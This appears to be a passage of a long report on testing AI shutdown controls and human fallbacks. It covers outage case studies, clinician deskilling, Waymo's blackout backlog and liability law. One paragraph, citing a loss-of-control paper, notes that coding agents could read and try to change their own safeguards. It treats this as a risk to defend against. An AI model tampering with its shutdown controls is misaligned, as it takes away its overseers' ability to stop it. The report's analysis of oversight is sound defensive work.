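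The article's main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site around 2001. The site had begun to show delivery speeds, which each web server kept in a temporary store called a cache. If a cache failed, its server would query the main database instead. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, the whole site went down and Amazon's warehouses around the world stopped work. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have stopped customers from seeing delivery speeds.

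Amazon therefore prefers to run the main system and the backup continuously and use the results of both. A service might choose at random between their answers, so that a fault in either one is noticed soon. When a fallback is essential, the company tries to use it as often as possible in normal operation.

GitLab's outage gives this approach some support. GitLab recovered its data from an extra copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours before the accident, using a process that engineers ran every day to supply a test system. The official backup, which nobody used, was empty. But the daily process had only tested whether GitLab could make copies, not whether it could restore the real site quickly. The test system had slow disks, and copying the data back took around 18 hours.

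The same outage shows that a backup in constant use can suffer from the same problem as the main system, because the two are always connected. GitLab also had a spare database that continuously copied the main one. Heavy load that night broke the copying, and an engineer had erased the spare to repair it before the accident happened. Similarly, if attackers had broken into the developer's network, an earlier model running there might be compromised too, while a copy kept offline would probably be safe.

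For the hosted model, the developer could send 5 per cent of requests to the earlier model every day. Customers would soon notice if its answers had become poor or if their software no longer worked with it. But in an emergency the earlier model would have to handle all requests, twenty times its usual load, much as Amazon's database suddenly had to serve every web server. The developer would therefore still need to reserve enough servers and test them under full load. It also couldn't use an earlier model that it had withdrawn as unsafe.

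Routine use can exercise parts of a full shutdown, but it can't replace tests of one, because no company can close its whole service as part of its daily work. The developer could use the emergency script whenever it retires a model version or takes servers out for repair, instead of keeping a separate procedure for those tasks. The commands would then get regular use, although this would not test the decision to stop everything.

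### The risks of testing

#### Interrupted customers

Facebook's outage began when a command meant to assess its network's capacity disconnected the whole network instead, BTW Media reports from the company's account. A tool for checking such commands should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through. Facebook declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more about the tool, so it is unclear whether a test would have found the bug.

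To limit this risk, a developer can test the shutdown on a test copy first, then on a few real servers, and continue only if nothing unexpected happens. A ten-minute shutdown once a year would interrupt the hosted model for about 0.002 per cent of the year. Most customers could probably accept that with some warning, but a hospital might not. The developer could leave such a customer out of the drill, as long as it tests that customer's part of the shutdown separately.

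Starting with small tests doesn't remove all the risk, because some problems appear only when everything stops at once. Facebook's address servers, which help the rest of the internet find the company's sites, automatically withdrew from the internet when they lost contact with its data centres. That may be sensible when one location has a fault, but on October 4 all the servers lost contact at once and became unreachable, although they were still working.

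#### A control left off

Engineers are less likely to leave a control disabled after a test if they don't have to change it for the test. For example, instead of editing a shutdown script to point at a dummy copy of the system, they could specify the target each time they run the script, so there would be nothing to change back. If a test does require disabling a control, an automatic alarm should sound when the planned test time is over.

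#### A control that outsiders could trigger

Tests can give more people access to a shutdown control. The developer can reduce this danger by creating test keys that stop only a test copy of the AI. It should also try to shut down the test copy with an expired key and with the key of someone who lacks permission, and count the test as failed if either key works.

The developer may need to keep AI agents away from the control too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that coding agents inside AI companies can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, and could try to change them. The developer should store the closing script and its test results where the agents can't access them.

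Strong protection slows emergency response. Facebook's engineer, quoted by My TechDecisions, said better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is a reasonable choice for a social network. But Facebook's services were already down while its engineers waited to get in, whereas a dangerous AI model would keep running. The developer might therefore let one authorised person stop the model but require two to restart it. If a hospital depends on the system, a false shutdown could also be dangerous, so it might make sense to require two people for both.

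### What technical standards add

MANAGE 2.4, an item in NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, calls for organisations to have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or results don't fit their intended use, and to assign responsibility for those mechanisms. GitLab hadn't assigned anyone this kind of responsibility for its backups. But MANAGE 2.4 doesn't mention testing, so a company could claim to follow it with a control it has never tried.

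Two specialised documents focus more on testing. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 international specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable, covers the transfer of control between an AI system and a person or another system, and ways to verify and validate controllability. IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard from an engineers' association, is about designing autonomous systems that fail safely. Its scope includes measuring, testing and certifying this ability. Neither document is binding unless a law or contract makes it so. A certificate applies only to the system tested, so a developer that replaces its model would have to test again.

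*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends that regulators consider requiring regular figures on how controls perform, because a description of the controls can't show whether they are getting worse. Useful figures would include the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the usual restrictions. Exact figures could help an attacker, so the paper suggests giving them only to an auditor and publishing summaries. A developer could also report the date and result of its last full shutdown test with almost no extra work.

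## Does human takeover still work if nobody practises it?

Many fallbacks consist mainly of people. If the insurer in the hosted-model example stops its agents, claims handlers have to settle the claims by hand. The handlers are also a standby control and, like a neglected shutdown script, may not be ready when needed. To take over, they need the skill to settle a claim, up-to-date information on the claims in progress, enough colleagues, and time to get started. They can gradually lose all of these while the agents do the work, and nobody may notice until the agents stop.

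### Why automation makes takeover harder

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic explanation of why people may struggle to take over without practice. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to do the rest, including handling emergencies. But automation also removes the practice that prepared people for them. After years of only monitoring a chemical process, a once-skilled operator may control it like a beginner, overshooting each new setting and then having to keep correcting it. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, and handling that takes more skill than normal operation.

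Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once worked manually, and that their successors would never have had the same practice.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Those who ran plants by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm doesn't have that time. A claims handler who takes over from AI agents, for example, won't know which claimants the agents have already promised a payment.

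Having someone watch the system all day doesn't solve this. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working.

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and examples from industry, and did not measure how quickly people lose a skill when a machine takes over part of their work. Researchers have recently tried to measure this in medicine.

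### Did doctors get worse at finding polyps?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for bowel growths called polyps. The most important are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors in Norway before, during and after a period with AI.

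| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Second measurement | While doctors used AI on other days | After the AI was gone |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Success rate before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
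| Success rate afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |

The Polish fall of 6 percentage points is too large to be likely by chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or busier doctors could explain part of the fall. It was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

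The colonoscopies with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of these patients, a smaller share than the same group of doctors had found without AI a few months earlier. Perhaps the doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it, but a change in patients could also explain the drop.

Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused on days without it. If so, a hospital can't protect its doctors' skill just by scheduling some work without AI.

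The Norwegian trial found no significant loss in either group, but its results don't rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase (one did only 14), and others may still have been improving, which would hide a loss.

Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Doctors would then regain their skill in the long term, but a fallback has to work on the first day without AI, before that recovery.

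There is little other research. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not fall, although the doctors may also have improved with experience over that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that starting out with AI improved trainees' later work, but they studied only six doctors, which is very little evidence on Bainbridge's question about people who never learned to work without the automation.

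Pilots are a common comparison because autopilots do much of their flying. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their study from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, cited Haslbeck and Hoermann's 2016 paper, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. They also described their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. The comparison with pilots is imperfect because pilots may notice sooner than doctors that they are out of practice. A pilot who flies badly by hand sees the aircraft drift off course, while a doctor who misses a polyp may never find out.

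### When everyone needs help at once

Even well-practised people can fail as a fallback if there are too few of them. This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and the resulting delays added to congestion.

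According to a filing by Waymo (2026) with California's utilities regulator, lights began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

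SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026. It seems to have confused stops with cars, since only 829 Waymo cars were in the area. More seriously, it reported that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

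The remote staff answered this kind of request every day, so lack of practice was probably not the problem, but the spare capacity for a surge had stood idle. Waymo acknowledged that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and said it was now adapting the procedure to the size of the fleet. The procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but those never tested it with this many requests.

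Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but a power cut gives many cars the same problem at once, much as one neglected part disabled both breakers at the Salem nuclear plant.

Suppose ten employees can each answer one request a minute from cars that need help, and a power cut raises the number of requests to 15 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait half an hour. If better training made everyone 20 per cent faster, the wait at that point would still be 15 minutes. With five more employees, the team could just keep up. The original ten could also keep up if the cars sent a third fewer requests.

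Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests for help, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an alert. These changes are sensible but designed for power cuts. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should now require proof that companies could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also damage the mobile network and prevent the cars from reaching the remote staff.

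Outsiders can't work out whether a self-driving vehicle company has enough remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven such companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff have to help. It also found no federal standards for this work.

### Is an unstaffed fallback a control?

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby counts it as protection only if the company has enough staff who can still do the work without AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and says the company should treat the AI as something it can't do without, whatever is written in its risk register.

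One of Shelby's examples is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions. The firm could manage without the assistant because it still has a contact centre that could take over. The main danger is that managers will see how few customers call and cut the centre's staff until it can no longer take over, without any single cut looking like the removal of a safety control.

The argument is slightly too strong as a description, because an unprepared company can sometimes improvise, as Hugging Face did when it set up an AI model on its own machines to analyse the July attack. It is sound as a rule for planning, because a company can't count on improvising. It also exposes a gap in the yearly backup tests that EU financial firms must run, since a successful switch to other servers is little evidence that there are enough people to do the work.

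Shelby doesn't estimate what such a fallback would cost. Suppose the insurer's agents settle 2,000 claims a day, and a person can settle 20. Replacing the agents completely would take 100 people, who would cost $6 million a year at $60,000 each. If the agents were unavailable for one working week in ten years, the insurer would have spent $60 million to settle 10,000 claims on time, or $6,000 a claim. Few insurers would pay that, and it's hard to argue that they should.

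A smaller team makes more sense. If a tenth of the claims are urgent, ten people could handle those while the rest waited. When the fallback isn't needed, the team could settle 200 ordinary claims by hand every day. The fallback would then cost only the difference between their wages and the cost of having the agents do the same work.

Several insurers could also share a reserve team, but if they all used the same model, they would probably all need the team in the same week. Shelby warns about this kind of shared dependence on a few AI suppliers, which a company can't see by looking only at its own systems.

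The number of people a company needs to take over from an AI depends largely on how long the work can wait. Most insurance claims can wait a week, but emergency patients can't. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. A driverless taxi company may do better to invest in a car that can reliably park itself out of the way than in another remote assistant.

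### How to keep people ready

| What people need | Upkeep | How the insurer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Regular work without AI, and simulator sessions | Handlers settle sample claims that have known correct answers |
| Current information | A list of unfinished claims that handlers can open without the agents | A handler identifies every payment still in progress |
| Enough colleagues | Minimum staffing, set for a surge | Those on duty settle a full day's urgent claims |
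| Time | Timed handovers | Handlers make their first correct decision before the most urgent claim is overdue |

#### Work without the AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose regular "AI-off" practice for doctors, in routine work or in simulation. They don't object to doctors spending less effort on tasks AI does well, as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors would need without it. A hospital therefore has to decide which skills those are.

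Practising without AI on real patients may do some harm. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors found polyps of 5 mm or more in 39.5 per cent of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 31.9 per cent before they had it. If the AI caused that difference, a trainee who did 20 colonoscopies a year without AI would find such polyps in one or two fewer patients. AI made no significant difference for the experienced doctors, so practising without it would probably do their patients little harm.

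Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track results with and without AI separately. That matters if doctors can get worse despite regular practice, as the Polish study suggests. But it works better for a whole department than for one doctor. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known polyps could reveal a weak doctor much sooner, because the hospital would know about every miss.

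#### Simulators

A simulator can be very basic if people only need to learn how a process generally behaves, but Bainbridge considered an accurate one necessary for training fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of responses to particular faults. The insurer's trainer could delete some of the agents' notes from a set of old claims and ask the handlers to work out what had already happened.

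People may need more of this training as automation improves, because they get less practice from real failures. A company that automates to reduce staff costs may not have budgeted for that.

#### Minimum staffing

The insurer should count only the handlers who are on duty and have practised recently. If it needs ten and has seven, it should log an impairment, as it would for a broken script, and either find three more or reduce what the agents do until it has them. Without such a rule, each small staff cut could go unnoticed, as in Shelby's contact centre.

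#### Timed handovers

The yearly unannounced drill can cover the handover to people if the organiser also measures how long the handlers take to make their first correct decision. A handler who starts typing after two minutes but pays the same claim twice hasn't taken over successfully.

The result should determine how the system works. If handlers need 20 minutes to catch up, the claims have to be safe for at least that long without them. Otherwise the insurer must speed up the handover or automate the first response. Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to processes that can go wrong within seconds, too fast for a person to respond, however much they practise. She concluded that these processes need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build them if that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable.

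## Who is liable when a standby control fails?

A company whose standby control fails may have to compensate the people harmed. How much its maintenance record matters depends on the legal standard. Under an absolute duty, the company is liable if the control did not work, however carefully the company maintained it. Under a duty of reasonable care, it is liable only if it did less than a careful company would have done. In product liability, the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a maker that took care can still be liable.

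### Absolute duty

In July 1994, a postman named Stark was delivering mail by bicycle in Hull when part of the front brake broke and jammed the wheel. He went over the handlebars and was seriously injured. The bicycle was in its fourteenth year. The Post Office normally replaced bicycles after ten years but had judged this one fit for a few more. The trial judge found that even a perfectly rigorous examination would not have revealed the defect, and that the Post Office had not been negligent.

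In *Stark v Post Office* (2000), the Court of Appeal ruled for Stark. The regulations then in force, like the current ones, required employers to keep work equipment in efficient working order and good repair. The Post Office's lawyers argued that this meant only as far as was reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Waller refused to add those words, because courts had long treated a duty worded like this one as absolute.

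The main precedent was *Millar v Galashiels Gas Co Ltd; Galashiels Gas Company Ltd v O'Donnell*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1949. A lift's brake had failed. The company lost even though it had taken every practical step to keep the lift safe and nobody could explain the failure. Lord Morton thought Parliament had wanted to spare injured workers from having to identify a precaution their employer should have taken.

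Lord MacDermott pointed out that "maintain" can mean either working on something regularly or keeping it in a certain state. In the lift case it had the second meaning, because the statute defined "maintained" by the condition of the machinery. The House of Lords later reached the same result for mining machinery in *Hamilton v National Coal Board* (1960), although the mining statute had no such definition.

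The AI Kill Switch Act also uses the word "maintain". US courts don't have to follow British ones, but these cases support reading the bill as imposing a duty of result, subject to its 30-day exemption.

An absolute duty suits standby controls because the injured person doesn't need to know when anyone last tested the control. The main objection is that the duty is unfair to a company that did everything it reasonably could. The *Explanatory Notes, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013) record that a government-commissioned review raised this objection in 2011, and Parliament largely accepted it. Under the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013), a breach of health and safety regulations "shall not be actionable" unless regulations specifically allow a claim.

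The change took effect on October 1, 2013. An employee in Stark's position would now generally have to prove negligence, and would lose on the trial judge's findings. The duty to keep equipment in working order is still absolute, but the usual way to enforce it is now prosecution.

### Reasonable care

#### Following the industry's custom

The best-known US case on industry custom is The T.J. Hooper, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when the barges sank in a gale. The tugs' masters would have known to take shelter if they had heard the radio forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, so these owners could argue that they had followed normal practice. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

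The tugs had radios, but these were the masters' own sets, which the owners did not supervise and which did not work. The case was therefore partly about upkeep. An AI developer could not escape liability merely by showing that its competitors don't test their shutdown scripts either. Industry custom is still evidence of what is reasonable, so a developer that tested less than its competitors would be in a weaker position.

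#### Weighing the cost

In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested judging a precaution by comparing its burden with the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and started leaking. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have saved it, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

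Suppose a developer could run shutdown drills for $200,000 a year. The drills would cut the chance that the control fails when needed from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. The developer expects to need the control once in twenty years, and a failure would cause $100 million of harm.

| | No drills | Drills |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demands a year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of failure on demand | 40% | 5% |
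| Expected harm a year | $2 million | $250,000 |
| Cost of drills | $0 | $200,000 |
| Total | $2 million | $450,000 |

The drills cost $200,000 a year and prevent $1.75 million a year in expected harm, so a developer that skipped them would fail the test. They would still be worth their cost if the control were needed only once in 175 years.

The same test shows when a developer has done enough. If a second set of drills also cost $200,000 but reduced the probability of failure only from 5 to 3 per cent, it would prevent just $100,000 of expected harm a year, so the developer would not be negligent for leaving it out.

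These calculations count harm to everyone, so they favour testing much more strongly than the fines in the proposed FRONTIER Act do. But nobody has a good estimate of how often a developer will need to shut down a model in an emergency. After a disaster, the estimate a careful company would have made beforehand can look far too low. US courts rarely do such calculations anyway, and usually ask juries only whether the defendant took reasonable care.

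#### Continuing to operate with a broken control

A company that finds a broken control and keeps operating is not automatically negligent. In Latimer v AEC, a British case from 1953, a worker fell on a factory floor left slippery by flooding. Lord Porter was not persuaded that a reasonably careful employer would have taken the "drastic step" of closing the factory. A court might similarly accept that a developer could run its model for a day while it repaired the shutdown script, particularly if staff at the cloud host were ready to switch off the servers. It would be less likely to accept this if the developer already had signs that the model was dangerous.

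### After the sale and after a promise

US product law developed around sellers that lose control of their products once they sell them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that judges often follow, supports a duty to warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on factors such as how serious the risk is and whether the seller can find the users. Sellers generally have no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it, but a seller that chooses to start a recall can be liable for carrying it out carelessly. Some states don't recognize even the duty to warn after a sale.

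These rules fit a hosted model badly because the developer still runs it. A claimant would probably do better to argue that the developer ran its service negligently. US courts have also not settled whether AI services are products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, but that was an early ruling by a trial court.

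A company that provides a safeguard voluntarily can take on a duty to maintain it. The US Supreme Court applied this principle to a lighthouse in Indian Towing Co. v. United States (1955). A tug had run aground after the light went out, and the plaintiffs alleged that the Coast Guard had not checked the light for more than three weeks. The Coast Guard did not have to operate a lighthouse there, but once sailors relied on the light, the Coast Guard had to take reasonable care to keep it working, discover any failure, and either repair the light or warn people. The duties at issue for AI shutdown controls are almost the same.

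A developer's safety policy could have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital decides not to build its own cut-off because the developer has promised to test the shutdown every year. If the developer stops testing, the hospital's patients have a good argument that the hospital relied on the promise. Someone with no connection to the developer or its customers has a weaker argument, and would usually have to show that the developer had increased the danger or taken over a duty that someone else owed. The rule mainly covers physical harm, so it would do little for an insurer that had lost money.

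Holding developers liable for breaking their published commitments may encourage them to promise less. Claimants can compare a company's conduct with a published test schedule, but a vague statement about responsible shutdown is much harder to breach.

### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software is a product under the Directive even if customers only use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

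A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider all the circumstances. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, these include its failure to prevent that damage. A separately sold tool for stopping runaway AI agents would probably be such a product. A shutdown script inside the developer's own service is a less clear case, because the service has other purposes. A court could still decide that people are entitled to expect a developer to be able to switch off its AI service.

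#### Faults that arise later

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from missing updates that were necessary for safety, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. So if a developer's own update breaks the shutdown path in March, the developer can't defend itself by proving that the path worked at launch in January.

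The Directive expressly imposes no duty to supply updates. The manufacturer can leave the fault in place, but may have to pay for the harm. If the manufacturer supplies a safety update and the product's owner doesn't install it, the manufacturer is generally not responsible for the missing update.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge then available. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence is unlikely to help with a fault that an ordinary shutdown test would have revealed.

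#### Harm that the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. They can't claim for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with terms under which customers of the bank JPMorgan bear the losses their AI agents cause. The insurer in the hosted-model example could not use the Directive to recover money that its agents had wrongly paid out.

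Hugging Face could not have used it after the July break-in either, because Hugging Face is a company and the research model OpenAI was testing had not gone on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) gives this kind of harm during testing as one reason for renewed calls for European AI liability rules. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. By October 2026, the European Parliament's centrist groups were divided over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

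#### National laws

EU countries had to write the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on November 3, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another twelve countries had started, and thirteen had reported no significant progress. The count was already out of date because Germany had published its new law on October 27. On December 4, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had still not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

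The delays matter because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that is late, courts must interpret the existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but they can't always do so.

Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A model that went on the market in October 2026 would therefore start under them, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, would bring it under the new rules.

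The Directive does not apply in Great Britain. On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products too. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission is expected to publish its final report in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

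### Would a working control have prevented the harm?

A claimant who proves negligent upkeep must usually also prove that the missing maintenance or test was the reason the control was broken, and that a working control could have prevented the harm. No inspection could have found the defect in Stark's bicycle, so inspecting it more often would have made no difference. But the duty in his case was absolute, so he only had to show that the brake had failed and caused his fall.

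Whether a missed test would have found a fault can depend on when the fault arose. Suppose a developer should have tested its shutdown path in June but didn't, and an emergency came in August. If an update broke the path in May, the June test would probably have found the fault. If an update broke it in July, the June test would have passed, and the claimant would have to argue that the developer should have tested again after the update. A log of software versions, like the one that EU machinery law will require, could show which update broke the path.

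The answer to the second question depends partly on whether anyone would have used the control. In McWilliams v Sir William Arrol, a British case from 1962, a steel worker fell to his death after his employer failed to provide a safety belt. His widow lost because the evidence showed he would not have worn one. Similarly, OpenAI's staff decided on June 27 not to stop a test run, so a broken stop control would have made no difference that day.

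Even when people use a shutdown control, it may take effect too late or fail for other reasons. The Deepwater Horizon's well, for example, might have stayed open even if its blowout preventer had been properly maintained. A claimant may recover only part of a loss if some of the harm would have happened before a working control could take effect.

#### When no test records exist

The claimant normally has to prove causation. For a time, British courts required an employer that had broken a safety rule to prove that its breach had not caused the injury. The House of Lords ended that practice in Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956).

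Proving liability is difficult for someone harmed by an AI system, because the developer has most of the evidence. US courts can penalise a company for destroying records, but that does not clearly help when the company never tested the control and so had no records to destroy. The lack of records is good evidence that the company did not test, but much weaker evidence of what a test would have found.

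The EU Directive helps with some of these problems. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the order covers only evidence that the manufacturer has or can compile from existing material. If a developer admits that it has never tested its shutdown control, this presumption doesn't apply, because the developer has not refused to disclose anything.

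Other presumptions may apply instead:

- An obvious malfunction during normal use is enough to presume a defect. A stop button that plainly does nothing might qualify.
- A product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective if the rule exists to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The EU AI Act's stop requirement could be such a rule once it applies.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

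The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these, and a recent successful test would be useful evidence. This gives developers a reason to test even though the Directive doesn't require it.

Some countries go further. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", according to Eversheds Sutherland, so ordinary difficulty may be enough there. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from companies that aren't being sued, such as software suppliers. A patient suing a developer could therefore ask for the cloud host's logs, though the host could withhold its trade secrets. If the host refuses without good reason, it may face a penalty, but the court won't presume a defect.

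Italy has made proof easier in claims outside product liability too. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since September 30, 2026, under which courts presume causation if the damage results from a breach of the EU AI Act. Courts can order companies to disclose system logs and information about human oversight. The decree also makes it a crime to omit certain safeguards for high-risk systems if this endangers people. The decree can have little effect on the stop requirement until the Act's high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

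The Law Commission has suggested a compromise for cases where a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, the company would have to either accept that the product was defective, with damages starting at 50 per cent, or try to disprove the defect and risk paying in full. A developer with good test records would be more likely to fight the claim, while one with no records might prefer to accept the 50 per cent starting point.

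### Dividing responsibility between companies

A failed shutdown may involve the developer, the deployer, the cloud host and a maintenance contractor, and it can be hard to determine which of them are liable. Under the EU Directive, an injured person can claim the full amount from any company that is liable, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others.

| Company | Position under the EU Directive | Other possible claims |
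|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liable as manufacturer of the model, or of a component in someone else's product | Negligence, or breach of its contracts with deployers |
| Deployer | Liable as a manufacturer if it develops its own agents or substantially modifies a product | Negligence towards people its agents affect |
| Cloud host | Unclear; perhaps liable if its service counts as a component | Mainly breach of contract |
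| Maintenance contractor | Not liable for ordinary repairs | Negligence or breach of contract |

The insurer in the hosted-model example is a manufacturer under the Directive because it built its own agents, and the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If those agents wrongly cancelled approval for urgent treatment and a patient became seriously ill, the patient might be able to claim from the insurer without proving negligence.

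The cloud host's liability depends on whether its service is a "related service", one that a product needs to perform its functions. A related service counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control, but internet access does not. Whether renting out servers counts is debatable. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) reports that the Law Commission would leave such services out of British law because claimants can sue the producer directly.

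The Directive doesn't cover repairers unless they substantially modify the product. A contractor that put a shutdown switch back incorrectly would therefore not be liable under the Directive, though it could still be liable for negligence and, as at Buncefield, face prosecution.

#### What a contract should require

Contracts matter most for financial losses, which product liability doesn't cover and which are hard to recover in negligence. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, an interview with the lawyer Nikki Bhargava, reports that some companies already ask AI suppliers for shutdown controls in their contracts. Bhargava considers such contracts important for dividing liability, because it can be hard to tell whether the harm came from the model, the customer's data or how the two companies managed them.

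A promise to provide a shutdown control has limited use because the supplier can argue that delivering the control fulfilled the promise. A better clause would require a specific result, such as closing the insurer's access within ten minutes of a request. It would also require a test every year and after substantial changes, give the insurer the results, and require both companies to report any impairment. Without the right to see the results, the insurer might not learn of a missed test until after an emergency.

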